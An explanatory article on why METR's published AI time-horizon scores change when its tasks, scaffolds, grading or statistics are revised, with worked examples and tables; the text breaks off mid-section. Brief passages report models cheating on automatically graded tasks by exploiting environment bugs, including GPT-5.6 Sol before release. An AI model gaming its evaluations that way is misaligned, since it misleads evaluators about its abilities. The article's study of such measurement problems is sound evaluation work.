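# How published AI model scores change when evaluators revise their methods

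## How a model score is made and what can change after publication

Independent evaluators give AI models a fixed set of tasks, count the successes and publish the result as a score. They sometimes change the score later. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests how far AI models can work on their own, published a figure of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised the figure to 214 minutes because it had changed its tasks and the software that ran the test. The model itself was the same.

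A revision is a change to a model's published score when the model itself has not changed. A vintage is the set of scores in one publication, before any later revision. For example, 138 minutes belongs to one vintage of METR's scores and 214 minutes to the next. Revisions matter beyond the evaluators. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many leading AI developers have committed to using capability measurements when they decide what safeguards a model needs.

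METR reports a model's score in minutes, as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the score measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can keep working. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures. METR also publishes its analysis code, much of its data and a log of corrections, so a reader can trace a score from the first task to the trend line.

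The steps below produced the figures of 2025 and January 2026. METR has since extended the method again, in an update published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Tasks and human time

The task suite is the fixed collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues began with 170. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. One mid-length task, which took people 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another and write a program that does the conversion. Similar tasks form a family of one to 20 tasks.

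To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it under timed conditions, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean is defensible because one very slow person can raise an ordinary average a lot. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a later note for METR on the method's limits that ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%.

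METR also leaves out failed attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Kwa acknowledges that the measured times would be longer if METR instead treated a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. In the January 2026 suite, METR had human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so most of the long tasks' lengths were estimates.

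These task lengths are approximate. In March 2026, METR's analysis of its own modelling assumptions compared repeated human attempts at the same task, and compared estimates with later attempts. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's inferred true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimated at eight hours could plausibly be a three-hour task. Human time in this series also means the time a capable newcomer would take, which can be much longer than an experienced maintainer would need. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

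### Attempts and grading

A language model on its own produces text, so to work on a task it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it step by step. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures that seem to come from the setup. Then it runs the model on a separate, larger test set, with a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It makes several independent attempts at each task, about eight in the original paper and six in the procedure on its current page. The system that launches, runs and records the tests sometimes breaks down during the roughly one thousand attempts, and METR has to restart some of them.

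A grader, which in METR's suite is a program, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Some tasks have a clear right answer. Others are scored on a continuous scale, and for those METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model that falls just short of the threshold gets a zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

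Models can cheat on automatically graded tasks, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Software flags suspicious attempts, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide which results to re-score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating attempts.

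### From successes to a time horizon

At this point METR has a success rate for each task and a human time for each task. It turns them into one number by fitting a curve. The model behind the curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task, *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR estimates for each AI model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task's human time equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, is the slope: it sets how fast the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

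The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. It amounts to the claim that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*) raised to the power *β*. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and solving for the task length that gives those odds yields the 80% time horizon:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take a model with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.6. One quarter to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 6 minutes. A model that manages hour-long tasks half the time would manage only six-minute tasks four times in five. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. The predictions for the two cases are:

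| Human time of the task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 98% |
| 6 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% | 11% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1. The slope was shallower for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's corrected fit gave it a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to a slope close to the 0.6 in the example.

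A single slope sets the shape of the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Kwa notes that a model that improves only on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its better results on the longest tasks flatten the entire curve.

To find *h* and *β*, METR looks for the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. In symbols, it maximizes

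$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task and *w* is the task's weight. The weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. Each task in a family of sixteen therefore gets a weight of one quarter, and the whole family counts for four times as much as a task that stands alone, where without weights it would count for sixteen. This keeps a large batch of near-duplicates from dominating the result.

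METR fits each AI model separately, so adding a new model to the chart cannot change an old model's horizon. The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, so if METR lengthened every human time by 25%, every horizon would rise by 25%, but the slopes and the rate of growth would not change. Errors that affect only some tasks are a bigger problem. Most of the longer tasks have no human attempts behind them, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025, a point Kwa attributes to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

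### The interval around the number

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data under the stated method. It computes the interval by bootstrapping, which simulates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. A program draws families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it draws tasks within each selected family and draws attempts within each selected task. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

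Kwa says these intervals have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for the strongest models because few tasks are hard enough to establish the upper end. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, METR first published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

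The interval covers only the sources of error that the bootstrap simulates. Every draw uses the same human times, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in those times. Every draw also fits the same kind of curve, although METR's March 2026 analysis found other curves that fit the data about as well. The attempts all come from one scaffold with one set of limits, and they were graded under one set of rules. METR reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis mostly leave the horizons inside the published intervals. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is in large part because the intervals are so wide.

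A revised score can fall inside the old interval and still have changed by a notable amount. The interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new draw of tasks. In a revision, most of the tasks usually stay, as METR cautions about its January 2026 change of suite, so a much smaller movement is worth noticing. The old interval is an even poorer guide if the evaluator keeps all the tasks and changes only the software, because most of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks.

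Errors in different models' scores also tend to be correlated. Tasks that take people equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for AI models, and a suite that happens to contain many tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single horizon. This reasoning holds only if all the models are tested on the same suite.

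### The trend line

To estimate a growth rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Steady doubling forms a straight line on such a plot, and its slope gives the doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240.

A doubling time can change even when no existing score is revised. Suppose three models are released six months apart. The first has a horizon of one hour and the second has a horizon of two hours, so the doubling time is six months. If the third has a horizon of eight hours, the best-fit line through all three points gives a doubling time of four months. That change reflects new information about AI progress. If the evaluator had instead rerun the second model and raised its score, the trend would also have changed, but because of new information about the measurement.

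METR's update log records both new models and corrections to existing scores. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. Each addition put a new point on the chart without changing the old ones. On 3 March 2026, however, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty term in the curve fit, and this changed scores already on the page. To tell these two kinds of change apart, someone comparing two copies of the chart has to check each model's score, not just the headline doubling time.

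### Where a revision can enter

An evaluator can change a published score at five points. Four follow from the steps above. The fifth arises when an organization publishes a capability index, a single number estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. An index needs a rule for how much each benchmark counts, and changing that rule can change a model's score even if the benchmark results stay the same.

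The five differ in how much work it takes to bring an old model's score up to date:

| What changes | Typical changes | What an old model's new score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Adding, removing or rewriting tasks; correcting human times | New attempts at added and rewritten tasks; only a new calculation for removals and corrected times |
| Scaffold and run settings | Different tools, prompts, memory handling, token limits or infrastructure | New attempts at every task |
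| Grading | A repaired answer key, a different threshold, a new rule on cheating | Often just a second grading of recorded attempts |
| Statistical model | Another curve, other task weights, a corrected fit | A new calculation from stored results |
| Weighting in an index | Different benchmarks, or different weights for the same ones | A new calculation from stored benchmark results |

The last column matters in practice because companies withdraw old models from service. An evaluator can recalculate a withdrawn model's score but cannot give the model a new task. When METR changed its suite and infrastructure in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had scores. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a heavily altered scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend. To extend the trend back to 2019,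 METR kept the old scores for the earliest models and joined them to the new ones. Comparisons between models are fairly reliable when their shared errors cancel, but those errors do not fully cancel when an old score is compared with a new one.

A score can also change when a model is rerun with the same method, because AI models do not act identically every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results add much noise, but they can add a lot. If a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task, more than one in five sets of six attempts will have either at most one success or at least five. Most of this noise averages out over a couple of hundred tasks, but some remains. METR named random variation between runs,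 together with the new tasks, as a main cause of the changes it published in January 2026. When a revision involves rerunning models, the change in score always includes a little random variation as well as the effect of the new method.

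## Adding, removing and rewriting tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1, the task suite it had used since March 2025, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. METR moved its tests to different evaluation infrastructure as well, but that accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in scores.

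### What changed in the suite

The tasks come from three collections: SWAA supplies the single steps, HCAST the mostly software tasks and RE-Bench the machine learning research problems. All 73 new tasks come from HCAST, so METR's totals for each collection also reveal where the 15 removals fell:

| Collection | TH1 | Removed | Added | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps) | 66 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
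| HCAST (mostly software) | 97 | 13 | 73 | 157 |
| RE-Bench (research problems) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 15 | 73 | 228 |

The suite as a whole grew by 34%, but the part above the single steps grew by 56%, from 104 tasks to 162.

METR added existing HCAST tasks that it had left out of the original paper and that later passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or rewrote generally had a confusing description, an error in the scoring function, or a loophole that made cheating easy. A model looks weaker than it is when the instructions mislead it or the scoring function rejects a correct answer, and stronger when it exploits a loophole. Removing or fixing such tasks can therefore raise or lower a model's horizon.

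If METR kept all the tasks it updated, 102 tasks (170 minus 15 minus 53) carried over unchanged, which is 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one. The overlap is probably smaller among the tasks that matter for recent models, because up to 66 of the 102 may be single steps, and METR found in March 2026 that leaving out single steps altogether changes horizons by less than 10%. If all the updates fell on longer tasks, only 36 of the 162 longer tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged.

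Unlike adding a task, correcting a human time leaves the model's attempts unchanged and alters only the length assigned to the task. If METR decides that a one-hour task really takes two hours, a success on that task counts for more and a failure counts for less. With the slope of the curve held constant, a longer human time therefore raises the horizon whether the model solved the task or failed it, and a shorter one lowers it. METR corrected 26 human times in this update.

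Estimates of how long tasks take people are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1 (43%), but on only five of the 31 in TH1.1 (16%), even though long tasks had become more important.

Estimates for the longest tasks are also likely to be too high on average, because when estimates are noisy, the tasks at the top of the range tend to be ones that were overestimated. As a check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, and METR takes this as a sign that the long horizons don't result from gross overestimates of long tasks.

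A consistent error in the human times across the whole suite would distort time horizons more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise horizons by 28–47%. Both effects are at least as large as most of the changes METR published in January 2026.

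### Old and new horizons

METR's comparison gives both an old and a new 50% time horizon for seven models. The figures below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the upper end of each interval divided by the estimate.

| Model | Change | TH1 | TH1.1 | Upper end ÷ estimate, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 1.9, 2.1 |
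| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 1.9, 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 1.7, 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | 1.7, 1.7 |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 1.8, 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 2.0, 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 4.4, 2.3 |

The estimated horizons of GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) and GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) fell, while those of all five models from 2025 rose. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4 1106's before the revision and 89 times as long after it. The wider gap also makes growth since 2023 look faster.

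METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. Six of the seven do, all except GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower bound of 4.0.

The new tasks account for most of this pattern. When METR ran three models on both suites using the old infrastructure, GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 56, and o3 rose from 94 to 116. METR also ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks using the old infrastructure, before the model went out of service, so the new software can't have caused its 35% fall.

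Stronger models do not always gain more, however. GPT-5 gained 55%, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. A model's gain depends on which of the added and repaired tasks it solves and on random variation between runs.

### Why new tasks can lower weak models and raise strong ones

One change of suite could make some models look worse and others look better because different models' horizons depend mainly on different parts of the suite. METR learns most about a model from tasks it might either pass or fail. Those tasks take a person a few minutes in GPT-4's case and a few hours in GPT-5's.

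METR's formula measures a task's difficulty only by how long the task takes a person. Two tasks that both take a person ten minutes count as equally hard, even if AI models nearly always solve one and nearly always fail the other. If the added short tasks are harder for AI models than old tasks of the same human time, a weak model's success rate at those lengths goes down and its horizon falls. If the added long tasks are easier for AI models than the old long tasks, a strong model's success rate goes up and its horizon rises.

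Here is a made-up example in which both happen. The suite gets as many new tasks as it already had at each length, and for simplicity each model's horizon depends on just two lengths:

| | Success on old tasks | Success on new tasks | Success on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, 4-minute tasks | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Weak model, 16-minute tasks | 33% | 7% | 20% |
| Strong model, 2-hour tasks | 67% | 93% | 80% |
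| Strong model, 8-hour tasks | 33% | 67% | 50% |

On the old tasks, the weak model's odds of success are two to one at four minutes and one to two at 16 minutes. The curve crosses even odds at eight minutes, halfway between those two lengths on a logarithmic scale. Adding the new tasks, without changing either model, makes the weak model's odds even at four minutes, so its horizon halves. By the same calculation, the strong model's horizon doubles from four hours to eight.

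Long tasks can also affect a weak model's score directly, because METR fits one curve to the whole range of task lengths. A model with a horizon of 8.5 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of about 8% on eight-hour tasks. If it fails every such task, adding more of them may lower the curve at that end by making the slope steeper, the horizon shorter or both.

Repairing existing tasks can also widen the gaps between models' scores. When a scoring function rejects correct answers to a difficult problem, only the models that can solve the problem lose points, so fixing the function raises only the stronger models' scores.

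### A slightly different quantity

More generally, METR thinks the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty" and so reflect a slightly different trend. It describes this as a slight change in "the quantity being estimated" and considers the better suite worth that change.

If METR drew two suites at random from the same very large pool of tasks, sampling error would make their horizons somewhat different, but both would estimate the same number, and larger suites would bring them closer together. If the second suite came from a different pool, the two sets of horizons could stay apart however many tasks METR added. The published confidence interval covers sampling error but not a change of pool.

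METR had no fixed rule for choosing tasks that would have kept the pool the same. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues described the suite as tasks meant to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, which many different suites would do. METR has set out other principles for task selection elsewhere. It acknowledges that updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria naturally leads to this kind of shift, and that it saw the need to define the distribution it wants to measure during the process.

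The choice of task pool matters even more across fields. METR's page of current figures reports that horizons in other domains have grown at similar exponential rates but from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A time horizon applies only to the kind of task measured, and "software tasks" is still a loose category.

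Chance may explain at least part of the January 2026 pattern. Every model faced the same new tasks, so a few unusually hard short ones would have lowered the scores of GPT-4 0314, GPT-4 1106 and GPT-4o together. The three falls are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and METR's "likely" seems about right.

### What the additional long tasks achieved

The clearest benefit of TH1.1 is the narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Its upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one. METR computes these intervals from repeated random draws of the tasks. Because TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, some draws contained mostly long tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve. Those draws had too few failures to constrain the fitted curve, which could extend to 20 hours or beyond. TH1.1 has 31 long tasks, so such draws are rarer.

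The other six models gained little. Their upper ends stayed at roughly twice the estimate or less, and for GPT-5 the ratio rose slightly. The old suite already had plenty of tasks shorter and longer than these models' horizons, including some that each model could solve and some that it could not.

The improvement was also short-lived. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks of the new suite, and METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was about five and a half times the estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't to bracket its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could establish that it was better than earlier models but not by how much.

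### The models left without a new score

The 19 models that METR did not re-estimate include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. METR could run the new tasks on GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, only because it did so before they went out of service.

This selection favours leading models. METR counts 11 of the 14 re-estimated models as state of the art, compared with 17 of the original 33. This is reasonable for estimating the trend, since the trend line follows the best models. But we can learn little from the January 2026 comparison about how the new tasks affected ordinary models, including the smaller and cheaper ones that many people use.

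Five fairly recent models had an old score but no new one in METR's comparison:

| Model | TH1 horizon, in minutes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 |
| Grok 4 | 109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 |

METR's March 2026 analysis added TH1.1 curves for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.1, but still has none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.

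When a model has no score on the new suite, it is easy to compare results from different suites by mistake. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes, 13% longer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 122. Comparing the most recent figure for each model, 214 minutes against 122, would put GPT-5 75% ahead. Most of that lead comes from the change of method. Sonnet 4.5 might well have gained from the new tasks too, as the other 2025 models did.

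### Removing the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI developers cannot train on them. In TH1.1, descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the single steps, 28 of the HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. The public copies come with a request not to use them for training. A model trained on them anyway could score well from memory, without the ability the tasks are supposed to measure.

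In March 2026, METR recalculated every horizon without the public tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon stayed within 5–10% of its value on the full suite, in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

To find out what was behind the fall, METR looked at the public tasks on which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not already succeeded every time. There were six:

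| Public task | Collection | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| NanoGPT chat training | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust code contests | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

Almost all the gains are on RE-Bench, whose problems have an outsized effect on a strong model's horizon. METR rates each problem at eight hours, a length at which the suite has few tasks. The problems' names also suggest that each is its own family. If so, each gets full weight in the fit, while a task from a large HCAST family gets much less.

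The evidence mostly suggests that training on the public tasks did not cause the jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, though its assurance is not independent evidence. METR's checks, which were simple, found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. The high scores are also believable because these problems involve optimizing code or a model, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that work, including on other tasks that Anthropic describes in the model's documentation.

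METR concludes that the result shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. METR could reasonably have used only private tasks from the beginning, and would then have published a horizon of about seven hours for the same model. Both figures lie inside the interval from 5 to 66 hours. For a model this close to the limit of the suite, the choice of tasks has a larger effect than any change in the January 2026 table except the fall for GPT-4 1106 and the rise for GPT-5.

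### The November 2026 suite

Within weeks of TH1.1's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it, and called for longer tasks. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

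The next suite followed in November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

Two of the open-ended tasks require judgement about research. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people.

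The longer tasks address the same problem as the January 2026 additions. METR cannot establish an upper limit on the strongest models' horizons without tasks that those models fail. However, the new lengths are estimates, which are hard to check for tasks that would take a skilled person weeks. TH1.1's weakness at eight hours is likely to be greater at these lengths.

The open-ended tasks address a different criticism. Lee points out that METR's earlier tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while people in real workplaces may not know what needs doing, or may disagree about whether someone did it well. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tasks.

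Open-ended tasks also make it harder to compare new scores with old ones. In its earlier work, METR found that AI models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of having a program score it. If an evaluator mixes such tasks into a suite of easily checked software problems, a model's horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse. If the evaluator keeps them separate, the horizon still covers only easily checked work but stays closer to what earlier versions measured. In either case, the surest way to measure the effect of a new suite is to run the same models on the old and new tasks, as METR did with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 in January 2026.

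## Changing the scaffold and the run settings

When METR introduced TH1.1, it also switched its evaluation infrastructure from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

### How the software affects a score

A scaffold usually works as a loop. It sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a command, and sends back the result with the conversation so far. Small details can decide whether an attempt succeeds. One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The prompt described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* includes an instruction not to modify the projects' tests. Without this instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and then fail the official tests, which expect the old name.

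A token budget caps how much a model can read and write in one attempt. Long attempts use it up quickly because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. A model that runs out either fails or has to submit its unfinished work. A larger budget therefore helps mainly on long tasks, and only until the model has as many tokens as it can use.

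A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long attempt the scaffold eventually has to drop or shorten some of it. This is called context management. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much context management can affect scores on a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The official harness (another word for a scaffold) discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also discarded the oldest messages.

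OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old messages instead of discarding them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and it reports no separate result for each setting. But the explanation is plausible, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before every move.

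### Vivaria and Inspect

To isolate the effect of its new infrastructure, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks under both systems, and three of them on the new suite as well. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks: Vivaria | Old tasks: Inspect | Change | New tasks: Vivaria | New tasks: Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | 6 | 5 | −17% |
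| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | 56 | 57 | +2% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | 116 | 119 | +3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | – | – | – |

On the old tasks, three horizons fell and two rose, and the average change was a fall of about 6%. That fits METR's view that the infrastructure explains relatively little of the January 2026 revision. For an individual model, though, changing the infrastructure could have as large an effect as changing the tasks. Either change alone reduced GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.

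METR then used a paired t-test to check whether each model really did better under one system. The test averages the differences in a model's success rate on each task and compares that average with how much the differences vary across tasks. Because both systems ran the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out, and the test can detect much smaller effects than one would expect from the published confidence intervals.

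GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and performed slightly better with Vivaria's version. If the infrastructure made no difference, the chance of two or more significant results in five independent tests would be about 2%, so at least part of the effect is probably real. Both models are from OpenAI, and the other three are from Anthropic. Vivaria's prompts or tools may have suited OpenAI's models better, but five models are too few to tell.

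Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose the most, by 34%, but METR does not report a significant difference for it. Its 95% interval under Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes. The old suite had so few long tasks that a small change in a strong model's success rate could change its time horizon a lot.

METR also looked for individual tasks that scored differently under the two systems, which could be a sign that a task was broken. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic pattern.

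### The four results for o3

METR's January 2026 comparison raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 121. The separate infrastructure test gives a slightly different final figure, 119 minutes, and also supplies the two intermediate results:

| o3's horizon | Vivaria | Inspect | Effect of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes | +3% |
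| Effect of tasks | +23% | +53% | |

The total rise from 94 to 119 minutes is 27%. If we change the tasks first, the new tasks add 23% and the new infrastructure then adds 3%. If we change the infrastructure first, the new infrastructure subtracts 17% and the new tasks then add 53%. Both calculations are correct, so how much of the revision came from the tasks depends on which change is made first.

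If the two effects were independent, o3 would have scored about 96 minutes with both changes, because the 17% fall from the infrastructure change and the 23% rise from the task change nearly cancel. It scored 119 minutes. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be applied gives a task effect of +37% and an infrastructure effect of −8%, but this is only a convention for dividing up the total. The two changes may really have interacted, for instance if o3 had trouble under Inspect with tasks that METR later repaired or removed.

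Random variation between runs is another possible explanation. The published intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks, so a rough calculation is a better guide to the size of this variation. Suppose o3's horizon depends mainly on 30 tasks, and o3 has an even chance of passing ten of them and always passes or always fails each of the others. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. With eight attempts per task, o3's average success rate on the 30 tasks would typically differ by two to three percentage points between complete runs. At a slope of 0.8, the horizon would then typically differ by about 13%, and in about one rerun in twenty it would differ by more than a quarter.

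By this estimate, the 17% fall on the old tasks is not much larger than an ordinary difference between reruns, and the 3% rise on the new tasks is well within the ordinary range. The paired t-test is stronger evidence because it uses o3's actual results, and it makes it likely that some of the fall on the old tasks is real. But the size of that real fall is uncertain, and the difference between −17% and +3% could easily be due to chance.

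METR published no comparison of the two systems for GPT-5, whose 55% rise was the largest in January 2026, so we can't tell how much of that rise came from the infrastructure.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

People who use AI models for programming mostly use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies have optimized for their own models. If models perform much better in these products than in METR's scaffolds, METR's time horizon estimates are too low. Nikola Jurkovic tested this with two models on the new task suite in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

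METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy and several times to propose actions. It then makes further calls to rate the proposals and carries out the best one. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start additional agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists.

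Jurkovic ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the horizons by bootstrapping:

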